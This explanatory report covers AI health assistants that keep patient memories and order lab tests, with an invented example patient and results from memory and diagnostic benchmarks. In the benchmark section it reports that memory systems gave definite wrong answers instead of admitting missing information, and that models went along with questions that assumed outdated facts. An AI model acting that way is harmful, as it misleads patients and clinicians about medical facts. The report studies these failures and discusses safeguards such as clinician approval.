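# AI systems that keep patients' records and order medical tests: safety and assurance

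## What are these systems, and how do they work?

The medical AI systems covered here talk with patients, record what they say, reread those records at and between later visits, and order laboratory tests. By the end of November 2026, several companies offered assistants that read a person's medical records, and at least one of these also kept memories of earlier chats. Researchers had also tested programs that choose tests for simulated patients. No publicly known service both keeps records and orders tests for real patients without a clinician approving the orders. Most of the evidence therefore comes from systems that do only one of these things, or from related uses such as AI that renews prescriptions.

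Interest in these systems comes largely from problems in primary care. Patients in US cities waited an average of 23.5 days for a nonurgent physical with a family physician, according to a 2025 survey by the staffing firm AMN Healthcare. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) reports that this is a 16 percent rise since 2009. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) quotes an executive of the hospital system Intermountain Health who expects up to 40 percent of today's providers to retire by 2035.

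Records are also scattered. Someone who has used three clinics may have three patient portals, none of which holds the whole longitudinal record (the patient's information from many visits and sources, in chronological order). OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) gives this scattering as a main reason for the product. Patients also forget things. Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon launches health AI agent on its website* reports that Prakash Bulusu, the chief technology officer of Amazon Health Services, had a physical, never went for the blood tests and forgot about them until his company's assistant brought them up in his first session. Such lapses are common, though this is one executive's account of his own product.

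### The model and the conversation

These systems are built around a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Ordinary conversations do not change the model, so the surrounding software must include any patient information the model should use in the text of every request. During a session, that text contains the developer's instructions, the exchange so far and the patient's newest message. Nothing carries over to the next session unless the software has saved it.

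An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions through software tools as well as writing text. The developer gives the model a list of tools, such as ones for searching the record, booking a visit or placing an order, and describes the information each tool needs. To use a tool, the model writes a short structured request instead of a reply. Conventional software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there, often through several rounds. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, counted a system as an agent if it had at least one of four features: a loop of this sort, the use of outside tools, memory across steps, or several coordinated modules. This definition is broad enough to include both a chatbot that only looks up guidelines and one that orders blood tests.

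Mrs. Dunn, an invented patient, is 68 and has type 2 diabetes and chronic kidney disease. She takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug of the type called ACE inhibitors. It can raise potassium in the blood by reducing how much the kidneys excrete, and too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm. Physicians commonly check potassium and creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys filter less, within a few weeks of starting the drug or raising the dose. On March 2, Mrs. Dunn's physician doubles her dose. That evening, she mentions to her clinic's AI assistant that she takes ibuprofen for her knee most days. Ibuprofen can harm the kidneys and raise potassium further, especially in someone with kidney disease who takes an ACE inhibitor. The clinic's medication list doesn't include it because she buys it without a prescription.

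### The persistent memory

Persistent memory is what the AI system itself stores about a patient and reads again in later sessions. It usually sits in a database in the cloud, that is, on servers that the company runs or rents. It is separate from the electronic health record (EHR), the official digital record that a clinic or hospital keeps. After Mrs. Dunn's first session the memory might contain these entries:

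| Stored entry | Origin |
|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes; chronic kidney disease | EHR |
| Lisinopril raised from 10 to 20 mg a day | EHR, March 2 |
| Potassium 4.9 mmol/L, creatinine 1.5 mg/dL | Laboratory result in the EHR, March 2 |
| Takes ibuprofen most days for knee pain | Patient, in conversation, March 2 |
| Repeat potassium and creatinine due by March 30 | The system's own inference from the dose change |

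The right-hand column shows the provenance of each entry, meaning who or what entered it, when, and from what source. Provenance matters because the entries rest on different kinds of evidence. A laboratory measured the potassium, Mrs. Dunn reported the ibuprofen, and the model inferred the due date from the other entries.

Systems store such material in several ways. Agents that work over several sessions often summarize earlier conversations or "embed" them, and then put them back into the model's input, as Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents*, describe. To embed a passage is to turn it into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. When a new question arrives, the software turns it into a vector *q* as well and scores each stored passage *m*, typically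 by the cosine of the angle between the two:

similarity(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (|*q*| |*m*|)

The passages with the highest scores go into the model's input. This step is called retrieval, and it means the model works from only part of the memory. If Mrs. Dunn asks about her kidneys, the creatinine result will probably score high, but a note about a sore knee may not, even though it is relevant. Designers can guard against such omissions with an ordinary structured database, from which the software fetches every current medication by field, whatever the question. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes memory systems that combine retrieval with a structured database.

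These systems need to track what remains undone as well as store the past. Lin and colleagues object that most health agents still treat each interaction as an isolated query, and that even those with a memory tend only to store and summarize exchanges. The fifth entry in the table addresses this by recording a task with a date, while the first four describe Mrs. Dunn. Only an entry like the fifth gives the system a reason to act before she returns.

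### The link to the health record

Most software reads the EHR using FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the standard format for reading health records and writing orders to them. FHIR divides a record into small typed units called resources. A diagnosis is a Condition, a prescription is a MedicationRequest and a laboratory result is an Observation. A program with the right permission can ask the clinic's server for all of Mrs. Dunn's potassium Observations since March 2 and get back a list, which may be empty. But much of any record is free-text notes, which must first be converted. Xu and colleagues describe an agent, Infherno, that turns notes into FHIR resources, and they list following the format's complex rules as one of the remaining difficulties.

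Companies get access to patients' records in different ways. ChatGPT users sign in to their provider's portal and consent to the transfer. With the patient's permission, Amazon obtains histories, medication lists, results and notes through the Health Information Exchange, a network over which US providers share records. An agent can also work without a data connection by operating the record software through its screens, as an employee would. *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (Landi, 2026) reports trials of this method for referrals and for prior authorizations, the approvals that insurers require before they pay for some treatments.

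A language model produces nothing until a program sends it text, so something also has to start the system between visits. A nightly schedule or the arrival of a new record can do this. Activation by events was rare in research until recently. Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, scored 49 studies published up to June 2025 and found it absent from about 92 percent of them. Consumer products have since begun to use it. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, current at the end of November 2026, ChatGPT may offer an update unprompted when new medical records sync or when a new trend appears in the user's Apple Health or Health Connect data (the health-data stores on iPhones and Android phones).

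Suppose a scheduler runs for Mrs. Dunn on March 23. The software finds the task due on March 30 and fetches the related entries. It then queries the EHR, which shows that a pharmacy dispensed the higher dose on March 3 and that no potassium or creatinine result has come in since the visit. The software sends all of this to the model, along with the instructions and the list of tools. The model outputs a request to the ordering tool.

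Rule-based decision support, which is decades old, could have got this far with a simple reminder rule that compares the prescription date with the laboratory date. The language model also records the ibuprofen, which Mrs. Dunn mentioned in passing and in her own words. A rule that reads only coded medication lists would miss it. With that entry in the input, the system has reason to request the test this week and to alert the physician to the combination of drugs.

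### Placing the order

In FHIR, an order for a test is a resource of the type ServiceRequest. The ordering tool fills in the patient, the person or system making the request, the reason, the date, and a code for the test from LOINC, an international catalog of laboratory measurements (2823-3 for potassium in serum or plasma, 2160-0 for creatinine). The "intent" field distinguishes a proposal from an order, and the "status" field distinguishes a draft from an active request. The tool sends the resource to the clinic's server, which checks whether the tool is allowed to create orders. If it is, and the request is an active order, the laboratory can draw Mrs. Dunn's blood. The results return as Observation resources that refer to the request.

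Most current products stop at the permission check. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT cannot edit a provider's records or write to any connected account. If Mrs. Dunn tells it that she has stopped a drug, the change goes only into her health profile in ChatGPT, not into her clinic's list. Amazon said when it launched its assistant at One Medical, the chain of primary care clinics it owns, in January 2026 that chats do not automatically enter the medical record. A patient can therefore have two records that disagree even when the software is working correctly.

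### Four steps of autonomy

The same potassium test can be ordered with more or less human involvement. At the first step, the system only notifies Mrs. Dunn or her physician that the test is due, and a person decides and places the order. In FHIR terms, this suggestion is at most a proposal, which doesn't authorize anyone to take blood.

At the second step, called prior approval, the system drafts the order and a clinician must accept it before it takes effect. The physician sees the two tests already filled in, with the reason beside them, and signs, edits or rejects them.

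At the third step, the system orders tests within a fixed protocol that the clinic's physicians write in advance. One rule might be that if an adult's ACE inhibitor dose has gone up in the past four weeks and no potassium result has followed, the system orders potassium and creatinine once. When a case fits the rule, the order takes effect immediately. Laboratories have long done something similar with reflex tests, which they add automatically when a first result is abnormal. At the fourth step, the system can order any test based on its own assessment. It might bring Mrs. Dunn's test forward because of the ibuprofen and add a urine test that no protocol mentions.

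The last two steps are both autonomous ordering, in which an order takes effect without a clinician approving it first. A clinician may still check some or all of the orders afterward, which is called later review. The two steps differ in who settled the medical question. Under a protocol, physicians settled it beforehand, and the software only has to establish that the patient fits, using the stored record. If the dose change reached neither the memory nor the EHR query, the software does not apply the rule and no order goes out.

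One system can pass through several of these arrangements with no change to the software. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes a Utah pilot by the company Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne creams and gels. A physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, reviews those for the next 400 patients weekly after they go out, and then spot-checks at least 10 percent a month. Autonomy in this sense describes the arrangement around the model and is a poor measure of the model's capability.

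Dinc and Ardic propose limiting agents' autonomy and requiring explicit clinical approval for high-impact decisions. In their example, a hypothetical agent monitors the clotting tests of a patient on the blood thinner warfarin and raises alerts, but a human must consent before any dose changes. Test orders are harder to classify. Drawing blood from Mrs. Dunn carries almost no risk, which is a reason to let the software order the test itself. But the result may lead someone to stop a drug that protects her, and if nobody orders the test, a dangerous potassium level may go undiscovered.

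### What exists at the end of 2026

Existing systems can be grouped by whether they keep a record of the patient over time and whether they order tests. Products have advanced much further in keeping records than in ordering tests.

| System | What it keeps or reads | What it does about tests |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health (consumer assistant) | Connected records, a health profile that the user can edit, memories from chats | Explains and compares results; cannot write to a provider's record |
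| Amazon Health AI (consumer assistant with a telehealth service) | Medical records, with the patient's consent | Explains results and can bring up unfinished tests; Amazon describes no ordering |
| Utah prescription pilots | Medical history and, for refills, pharmacy data | None; they deal with drugs and therapy plans |
| AMIE (Google research system) | A history taken before an appointment, with a summary for the clinician | Offers possible diagnoses; the physician provides the care |

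ChatGPT Health has the most explicit memory of the four. It draws on data from supported US hospital portals, One Medical, phones, wearables and Function Health, a company that sells laboratory testing. It can create memories from conversations, but not directly from synced records. In July 2026 it asked by default before using connected data in a reply. By late November the default had become a general setting that allows "low-risk actions". In its launch post, OpenAI warns that a medication may stay listed after the patient has stopped taking it, and asks users to check important details against the source.

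Amazon's assistant is closer to a clinical service because One Medical's clinicians support it. It books appointments and passes requests for prescription renewals to a clinician. According to Amazon's March 2026 description, one agent talks with the patient, others handle particular tasks, and "auditor" and "sentinel" agents monitor conversations and can escalate them to human providers. Before launch, Amazon's clinical team tested the assistant on synthetic conversations, which is a weaker test than caring for real patients. Fierce Healthcare reports that when the assistant refers a patient to a clinician, the patient can choose whether to share a summary of the chat. Bulusu's experience fits this design. The assistant pointed out blood tests he had forgotten after his physical, and he booked the appointment himself.

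Other large companies are building products in the same area. Fierce Healthcare lists Microsoft's Copilot Health, which combines records, wearable data and health history, and Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare, which it describes as a product for providers and insurers. Kayser reports that Amazon's cloud division sells clinics a phone agent that now handles routine administrative calls, such as those about appointments and refills, by itself.

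Research systems attempt more, but Xu and colleagues concluded from a review of 223 studies that most of the work remains in benchmarks and controlled settings. Vatsal and colleagues found treatment planning and prescription absent from about 59 percent of their 49 studies, whereas answering medical questions was among the most common abilities. AMIE is an exception that has reached a clinic. In 2025 it interviewed 98 patients before their primary care appointments while clinicians monitored the exchanges, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*.

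A search of the news at the end of November 2026 found no software that orders tests for real patients without a clinician's approval, though an unpublicized local arrangement may exist. The nearest public cases involve treatment. The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine* reported earlier in 2026 that neither the US Food and Drug Administration nor any state licensing board allowed a fully autonomous AI to practice medicine. In October, Utah allowed something close to this by agreeing not to enforce certain state rules against three companies. Their pilots cover refills of existing prescriptions, acne drugs and pelvic-floor exercise plans, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). An earlier Utah pilot, by the company Doctronic, renews prescriptions within set limits. KSL's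 *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reported that physicians were still reviewing every refill in the pilot's first phase and that the company expected to move soon to full automation. More pilots may follow, since a State of Utah document asks outside experts to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

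## How accurately does AI remember a patient?

In published tests, the best AI memory systems have answered from about 40% to more than 90% of questions correctly. The low scores come from open questions about synthetic conversations with many unrelated chats mixed in, and the high scores come from multiple-choice questions about real hospital records. Neither kind of test followed patients in an AI system's care, so both measure only memory, not its effect on patients' health.

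### Four designs and what each one loses

The simplest design keeps every conversation and document and puts them all into the model's input each time. This stores everything, but the input has a maximum length, measured in tokens (pieces of text, often a few letters long), and a year of conversations can exceed it. In *MedMemoryBench*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated about a million tokens of conversation per synthetic patient, while the whole-history system they tested accepted 128,000, about an eighth of that. Even a history that fits will contain old and new values of the same measurement, and the model may pick the wrong one.

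Retrieval avoids the length limit by fetching only the passages that best match the question. The software can compare vectors or count shared keywords with a formula such as BM25, which gives rare words more weight. Retrieval misses relevant passages that don't resemble the question, such as the note about Mrs. Dunn's sore knee. Similarity also does little to distinguish old results from new ones, because three potassium results from three different months match a question about potassium about equally well.

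A running summary keeps the input short in another way. After each session, the model rewrites a brief account of the patient. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedGraph*, describe any memory that grows session by session with one equation:

M*ₜ* = U(M*ₜ₋₁*, s*ₜ*)

Here s*ₜ* is the newest session, M*ₜ₋₁* is the memory before it, and U is the update step. When the memory is only a summary, U can draw on earlier sessions only through M*ₜ₋₁*. If the update on March 2 leaves out the ibuprofen, no later update can restore it unless Mrs. Dunn mentions it again. Summaries also tend to turn doses and dates into vague phrases such as "blood pressure drug recently increased".

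The fourth design stores structured facts with dates. A model reads each session and fills in fields: the type of fact, the person it concerns, the value and unit, the date of the event, and the source. Ordinary software can then sort the potassium results by date or list every current drug. This design loses whatever the extracting model misses and whatever has no field, such as Mrs. Dunn's reasons for taking ibuprofen. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PIA*, describe a cautious version that runs behind a consumer health assistant. In tests on synthetic users, the step that filters statements kept nothing it should have left out but missed about 11 percent of what it should have kept.

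Structured memories also differ in how they handle old values. Mem0, a general-purpose memory system, can overwrite or delete an earlier fact when a new one arrives, so it may not be able to answer questions about last year's dose. Other systems keep both facts and link them. Many products mix the designs. Letta, for example, always keeps a short block of key facts in the model's input and searches for everything else.

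### Six kinds of error

Each of these designs can leave Mrs. Dunn's memory wrong in several ways.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Omission | She mentions ibuprofen, and the memory has no entry for it |
| Invention | The memory lists a normal kidney ultrasound that she never had |
| Out-of-date fact | The memory still gives her lisinopril dose as 10 mg after the increase to 20 mg |
| Unresolved contradiction | The EHR lists lisinopril as active, she says she stopped it because of a cough, and the memory holds both without marking which is true now |
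| Wrong patient | She asks about her husband's warfarin, and the memory files the drug under her name |
| Guess stored as a diagnosis | The model suggests that her knee pain could be gout, and at the next session the memory lists gout among her conditions |

An out-of-date fact is hard to catch because it was true when the system stored it, and a check against the original source will confirm it. A stored guess is hard to catch because once the software records "could be gout" as "gout" in a field for conditions, the model treats the entry like any other diagnosis. Errors of every kind can carry over into later visits.

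### Memory for conversations

MedMemoryBench, from Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Ant Group, tests memory for long series of conversations. Wang and colleagues started with 20 profiles of people with chronic diseases, based on de-identified cases from Ant's health assistant. For each profile, language models wrote a year of illness and simulated about 100 conversations between the patient and a physician. Licensed physicians from Ant's medical department corrected the results. The team also planted facts that would matter later, such as allergies and budget limits. A noisier version added about 200 sessions per patient, in which the patient asked general health questions or questions on behalf of relatives.

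After every ten of the patient's own sessions, each system had to answer questions from what it had stored so far, 1,939 in all. Some asked for one drug or date, and others for the patient's latest state. The harder ones asked for advice suited to this patient, or for a chain of causes running through three to five stored entries. GPT-5.1 wrote the answers for all 13 memory designs, so differences in score came mainly from the memory. These are eight of the 13, with average accuracy in percent:

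| Design | Patient's own sessions | With unrelated sessions added |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history, up to 128,000 tokens | 51.6 | 38.8 |
| Letta (key facts always in view, plus search) | 51.2 | 41.6 |
| MemOS (extracted facts, plus search) | 48.2 | 41.0 |
| A-Mem (linked notes) | 44.8 | 29.3 |
| Search by vector | 42.2 | 40.8 |
| Mem0 (short extracted facts) | 39.2 | 35.8 |
| Search by keyword | 34.7 | 28.9 |
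| GraphRAG (a network of facts and summaries) | 33.7 | 32.0 |

The unrelated sessions lowered every system's average score. Plain vector search lost little and finished within a point of the best system, so more elaborate memory software had almost no advantage under the more realistic conditions. Every system did badly on questions whose answers depended on several entries, where the best score was 32 percent without the unrelated sessions and 16 percent with them.

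Strict marking makes the memories look somewhat worse than they are. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded most of the open answers and was instructed to fail correct advice that didn't draw on the patient's own details. Human annotators who regraded 200 answers agreed with it 87.5 percent of the time, but it accepted only 58 percent of the personal advice that they accepted.

When the model was wrong, it gave a definite answer 60 to 92 percent of the time, depending on the design, instead of replying that it lacked the information. Wang and colleagues also selected 87 questions directly relevant to safety, from five of the patients, and tested Letta, their top scorer, on them. It got 60 right, including 8 of the 12 on missed contraindications (reasons why a patient must not have a drug). Five invented patients are too few to measure accuracy reliably, but a clinic could not accept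 accuracy close to this level.

A memory system built for medicine can be more accurate. Zhang and colleagues' MedGraph attaches every fact to a named person and a date, links successive values of the same item, and gives the model a list of all the patient's recorded allergies and other safety facts with every question. On 967 of the noisier questions, it scored 51.9 percent, against 41.4 percent for the best of five other systems, but it still answered about half of the questions incorrectly. The gain came mostly from questions about dates and personal advice. On questions about the patient's latest state, Mem0 scored slightly higher, with 63 percent against MedGraph's 61. The team designed MedGraph after studying the other systems' errors, so an independent test would be more convincing.

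### Memory for hospital records

Real records pose a different problem because they repeat the same measurements many times. In *MedCache*, Chan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test called LEMMA-Bench from the records of 91 real patients in MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified hospital records. Each patient had at least eight admissions, and the average record spanned 5.8 years and held 2,125 laboratory results. Experts drafted 474 questions and kept 188, all multiple choice, after checking for errors and for questions that a model could guess without the record. Of these, 82 asked for one fact, 46 required values from several dates, and 60 combined evidence from different medical specialties.

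The team's own method, also called MedCache, works in four steps:

1. It turns each record entry into a fact with a value, a unit, a source and a period during which the fact holds.
2. It drops facts that no longer hold at the time of the question.
3. It sorts the rest into overlapping collections by specialty, so that potassium belongs to both kidney and heart medicine.
4. A small classifier picks the collections that the question needs, and one or more language models answer from them.

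The main comparison used Qwen 3.6-35B, a fairly small open model.

| Design | Correct (%) | Tokens read per question |
|---|---|---|
| MedCache | 93.6 | 8,700 |
| ClinicalAgents (two passes over a shared record) | 91.5 | 31,500 |
| MDAgents (one or several models, shared record) | 86.2 | 23,900 |
| Zep-style search for 20 facts | 73.1 | 3,900 |
| Whole record | 70.5 | 29,700 |
| MemGPT-style summary plus recent facts | 61.1 | 4,100 |
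| Retrieved passages | 48.9 | 14,500 |
| Mem0-style short list of facts | 38.1 | 1,600 |

MedCache beat ClinicalAgents by about four questions, which is well within the margin of error. In a rerun, MedCache scored 92.0 percent, the same as a simpler system in which every specialist model read one shared record. MedCache's clearer advantage is that it reads much less text. The scores for Zep, MemGPT and Mem0 are weak evidence of how those products perform, because Chan and colleagues imitated each one with a simple rule for choosing up to 20 entries.

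MedCache also did poorly on LongHealth, a tidier set of long synthetic case files. It answered 44 percent of questions correctly, while a model that read the patient's whole file got about 82 percent. Selecting facts seems to help when a record is full of superseded values, but to hurt when the record is short and clean enough for a model to read in full.

Out-of-date facts were the largest group of errors for seven of the eight existing systems that Chan and colleagues examined. In one case, the systems were asked for a patient's most recent partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot. The right answer was 38.6 seconds, but three systems gave 102.8, a result from earlier in the same admission. A physician who relied on the older result might think a blood thinner was acting far too strongly.

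Studies of conversations find a different mix of errors. Zhang and colleagues inspected 150 wrong answers from five memory systems. The retrieved material included another person's health information in 108 cases, gave only outdated information or left the current state unclear in 24, and lacked a safety fact that the answer needed in 18. The other person's information didn't necessarily cause the 108 errors, and the benchmark's designers had deliberately filled those histories with questions about relatives. Wang and colleagues examined failures of three systems and attributed about 40 percent to a search that missed the needed fact and about 20 percent to an older version of that fact. The most common error therefore depends on the setting. An assistant that a whole family consults is more likely to mix people up, and one that reads years of hospital results is more likely to return an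 old value. None of these counts has a category for guesses stored as diagnoses.

Both benchmarks also use only text and tables, so they don't test memory for scans or data from wearables. They supply every question, whereas a working system that runs on a schedule must determine for itself what to look up. The main models tested were not among the strongest available in late 2026, which may have lowered the scores. Neither benchmark includes clinicians' scores on the same questions.

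### Records that people keep

Charts kept by people contain plenty of errors too. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors* summarizes research indicating that at least half of EHRs may contain an error, often about medication. Copying is one cause. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) analyzed 104 million clinical notes and found that 50.1 percent of the words duplicated earlier documentation. Copied text is often still true, as with a record of a past operation, but clinicians who copy old notes can also record a patient's earlier condition as the current one. *From Sentiment to Signal* cites a hospital audit in which 92.7 percent of trainee physicians' progress notes contained copied material and 58 percent of the copied notes had errors.

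Patients who read their charts find some of these mistakes. In a US survey of 29,656 people, cited in *Patients' Experiences of Web-Based Access to Electronic Health Records in Finland*, one in five reported a mistake, and 40 percent of those considered it serious. A smaller survey, *Assessment of Patients' Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information*, found a rate of 12.4 percent (26 of 210 patients) and notes that some reported errors are really disagreements with the clinician. Patients will also miss errors they lack the knowledge to recognize. *Patients' perceptions of their doctors' notes and after-visit summaries* found that patients at clinics for low-income people noticed inaccuracies mainly in the problem list and the medication section, which the software fills in automatically.

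These percentages can't be compared directly with the benchmark scores, because the surveys count people who found at least one mistake anywhere in a chart, while the benchmarks count questions that a system got wrong. A chart with one error may still give the right answer to nearly every question. The kinds of error are similar, though. *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, an observational study of hospital teams, describes a resident who had recorded that a patient's feeding tube was already out but had to scroll down through the note to show where. An AI model can miss a fact that is in the record if its search program fails to retrieve it, much as a colleague could miss the resident's entry by not scrolling far enough.

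An AI memory that draws on the EHR contains the chart's errors and adds its own. If Mrs. Dunn's medication list is wrong, the memory will repeat the error and list the EHR as the source. Using AI to draft notes may reduce the amount of text copied from earlier ones. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports less copied text in emergency department notes written with AI help, but did not check whether the notes were accurate.

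### Is an imperfect memory better than none?

Developers can reply that even a flawed AI memory is an improvement, because patients forget and charts contain errors. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran a relevant test in *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management*, using 20 simulated users built from the diagnoses, drugs and laboratory values of real MIMIC-IV patients. A language model played each user for 90 days. The users talked about meals, symptoms, measurements and medicines, and often referred to things they had mentioned up to 25 days earlier.

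The five systems tested all ran on the language model Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro. HealthJev, the team's own system, stores facts about the user, reusable procedures and a log of past episodes separately. After each conversation, it selects what to keep. Another language model gave each day a score from 0 to 1.

| System | Mean daily score |
|---|---|
| HealthJev | 0.668 |
| MemoryBank | 0.634 |
| Mem0 | 0.593 |
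| No memory | 0.510 |
| Memp | 0.502 |

Three of the four memory systems did better than no memory. Memp, which is designed around procedures, did very slightly worse, but the difference may be due to chance, and the paper did not test it. The result supports the developers' reply, but not strongly. Questions that relied on earlier conversations came up on 86 percent of days, so a system without memory was bound to lose points. Each score also combined recall with privacy, numerical accuracy and general helpfulness, and no human graded any of the conversations. HealthJev beat MemoryBank for 15 of the 20 users.

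The reply also overlooks that a system without a stored memory can often look the information up. A system with no stored potassium value has to query the EHR, whereas a system with an old value may rely on it without checking. For anything in the clinic's record, memory should be compared with reading that record afresh. In Chan and colleagues' test, a model that read the whole record got 70.5 percent right, compared with 38.1 percent for the Mem0-style list.

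The ibuprofen is different because it appears only in Mrs. Dunn's conversation with the assistant. Without a memory, the assistant would lose this fact by the next session. An outdated entry would do less damage here, because the assistant could ask whether she still takes it. There is therefore a good case for using an imperfect memory to keep things that only the patient has reported, as long as the system treats them as points to confirm. The case is weak for laboratory results and prescriptions that the software can look up.

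*STALE* (2026) tested general assistants, not medical ones, on 400 situations in which new information made an old memory invalid. Models that could recognize a memory as outdated did not always act on the update. They also tended to accept questions that assumed the old information was still true. If Mrs. Dunn asks whether to take her 10 mg tablet with food, a model with this weakness may answer the question about food without mentioning that her dose is now 20 mg.

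### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Provenance.** Yoon and colleagues' PIA stores a word-for-word quotation with every record, along with the type of source, the date of the event and the date the user mentioned it. A reader can see that "ibuprofen most days" came from Mrs. Dunn and how long ago she said it. To keep the model's guesses out of the record, PIA's instructions also forbid it to record a drug, value or event that appears only in the assistant's own text, unless the user has adopted it. EHR software already keeps something similar. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* used logs from Epic, a widely used EHR, that label every character in a note by its origin, such as typing, copying or a template. Provenance makes errors easier to trace, including entries that someone planted on purpose. But none of these memory studies compared the same system with and without provenance, so its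 separate effect on accuracy is unknown.

When Chan and colleagues removed the validity periods from MedCache, its accuracy on questions that required values from several dates fell from 93.5 to 71.7 percent, or ten fewer correct answers out of 46. Overall accuracy fell from 92 to 84 percent. In another experiment, they added up to 20 outdated laboratory values and 100 irrelevant facts to the records. MedCache's accuracy stayed at 70.8 percent, while the accuracy of ordinary retrieval fell from 54.2 to 20.8 percent.

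The right period depends on the fact. A potassium result loses its value within weeks of a dose change, while a blood type doesn't change. Allergies are difficult because MedGraph shows the model every recorded safety fact each time and never withdraws one, which protects against omission but would keep an allergy recorded by mistake. Software can also check for conflicts when it stores a new fact, and *STALE* reports that a system of this kind improved results substantially. But automatic screening is far from perfect. HealthJev's filter, which screens lessons from completed tasks rather than facts about patients, agreed with the reference judgment 73.5 percent of the time on a set where guessing would give 50 percent.

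An ordinary identity check is very effective at stopping a model from using another patient's documents. When Chan and colleagues added other patients' documents to the LongHealth files, the accuracy of a model that read everything fell from 82.3 to 24.7 percent. When software removed those documents first, accuracy was 82.0 percent. The check needs a patient identifier on every document. It can't help when Mrs. Dunn discusses her husband's warfarin under her own login, because each fact then needs a label for the person it describes, as in MedGraph.

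Before using its memory, the system could request the current medication list and recent results from the electronic health record (EHR) through FHIR and compare them with its own entries. If they match, it continues. If the EHR has a newer value, such as the higher dose of lisinopril, the system updates its memory and keeps the old value with an end date. If an entry appears only in memory, as with the ibuprofen, or the two sources conflict, it asks the patient or alerts a clinician. The system should not automatically favor the EHR, because patients do find mistakes in medication lists.

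This procedure is sensible but untested. LEMMA-Bench supplies only hospital records, while the systems in MedMemoryBench and HealthJev's benchmark learn about the patient only through conversation. None of the three benchmarks therefore requires a system to resolve a disagreement between a memory and a chart. PIA's published description includes no comparison with a clinic's record either.

**Correction by the patient.** PIA lets users correct or delete their records, and ChatGPT's health profile is editable. Experience with patient portals suggests that many people won't use such controls. In a Swedish survey, *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record*, about 42 percent of those who found an error or omission did nothing about it. *Adolescent and parental proxy online record access* cites a study in which 56 percent of parents who found an error in their child's record reported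 it. Answering a direct question at the right moment, such as "Are you still taking ibuprofen?", is less work for the patient than reviewing a page of entries.

A system that corrects a wrong entry must also revise everything it inferred from that entry, and *STALE* found that models still handle these further changes badly. Suppose Mrs. Dunn explains that she never started the 20 mg tablets. The system then has to change the dose and also reconsider the blood test due on March 30, which it scheduled only because of the increase.

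## How well does AI choose which tests to order?

In simulated cases, the leading AI systems have chosen tests well enough to reach the right diagnosis more often than the physicians in the same studies. The main studies include almost no people who are well or only mildly ill, so it is still unknown how many needless tests the systems would order for them. The systems in these studies also keep little or no record of each patient over time.

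To order a test, the system has to choose the right one and enter the order correctly. For Mrs. Dunn, it has to recognize that her drugs and kidney disease make potassium and creatinine worth measuring now, then send the clinic's server a valid, active request for both tests. A system can do one of these tasks well and still fail at the other, either by correctly entering an order for a pointless test or by choosing the right test and leaving the order as a draft that nobody sees.

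### MIRA and the simulated emergency department

The fullest evaluation so far of how well AI chooses tests used MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), a German research agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, published in *Nature* in June 2026, describes how Kather and his colleagues ran MIRA on 574 emergency cases from MIMIC-IV, the hospital database that also supplied the records for LEMMA-Bench. Each case had one of eight diagnoses: appendicitis (148 cases), an inflamed gallbladder (129), pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung; 90), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel; 54), pancreatitis (52), urinary tract infection (49), pneumonia (29) or pancreatic cancer (23).

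A second language model plays the patient. It sees only the documented history of the present illness and is told not to reveal a diagnosis or invent symptoms. MIRA questions this patient, requests the examination findings, and then orders blood tests, cultures or scans in a sandbox, a copy of a record system cut off from real care. MIRA has eleven tools and more than 85,000 options, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. Each order goes out as a FHIR request, and the software returns the patient's earliest real result for that test, or "N/A" if the hospital never did it. MIRA then revises its plan and eventually admits the patient with a diagnosis and a treatment. It must pick blood tests one at a time from a list of about 250, because the team left out the ready-made panels that physicians usually select.

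MIRA handles a single emergency visit and has no persistent memory. It could read documents from earlier encounters only in the pancreatic cancer cases. Google's AMIE works across visits, and in simulated cases its investigations were more precise than those of primary care physicians, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on both systems.

Ten physicians worked through 311 of MIRA's cases, with the same simulated patient and choice of tests. The first group had four residents and two specialists. After referees objected that this was a weak comparison, the team recruited a second group of four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years of experience and made it the main comparison. Each case went to one physician from each group.

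MIRA reached the right diagnosis in 87.8 percent of cases, compared with 78.1 percent for the physicians. Nature Asia attributes the 78.1 percent to a panel of six, but the case counts in the paper's supplement fit the four board-certified physicians instead. Only MIRA was right in 48 cases, and only the board-certified physician was right in 18, a difference of just under 10 percentage points. The same calculation puts the group of six at about 72 percent. MIRA's lead over the board-certified physicians is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0003), although no single disease showed a clear difference after the team corrected for making eight comparisons.

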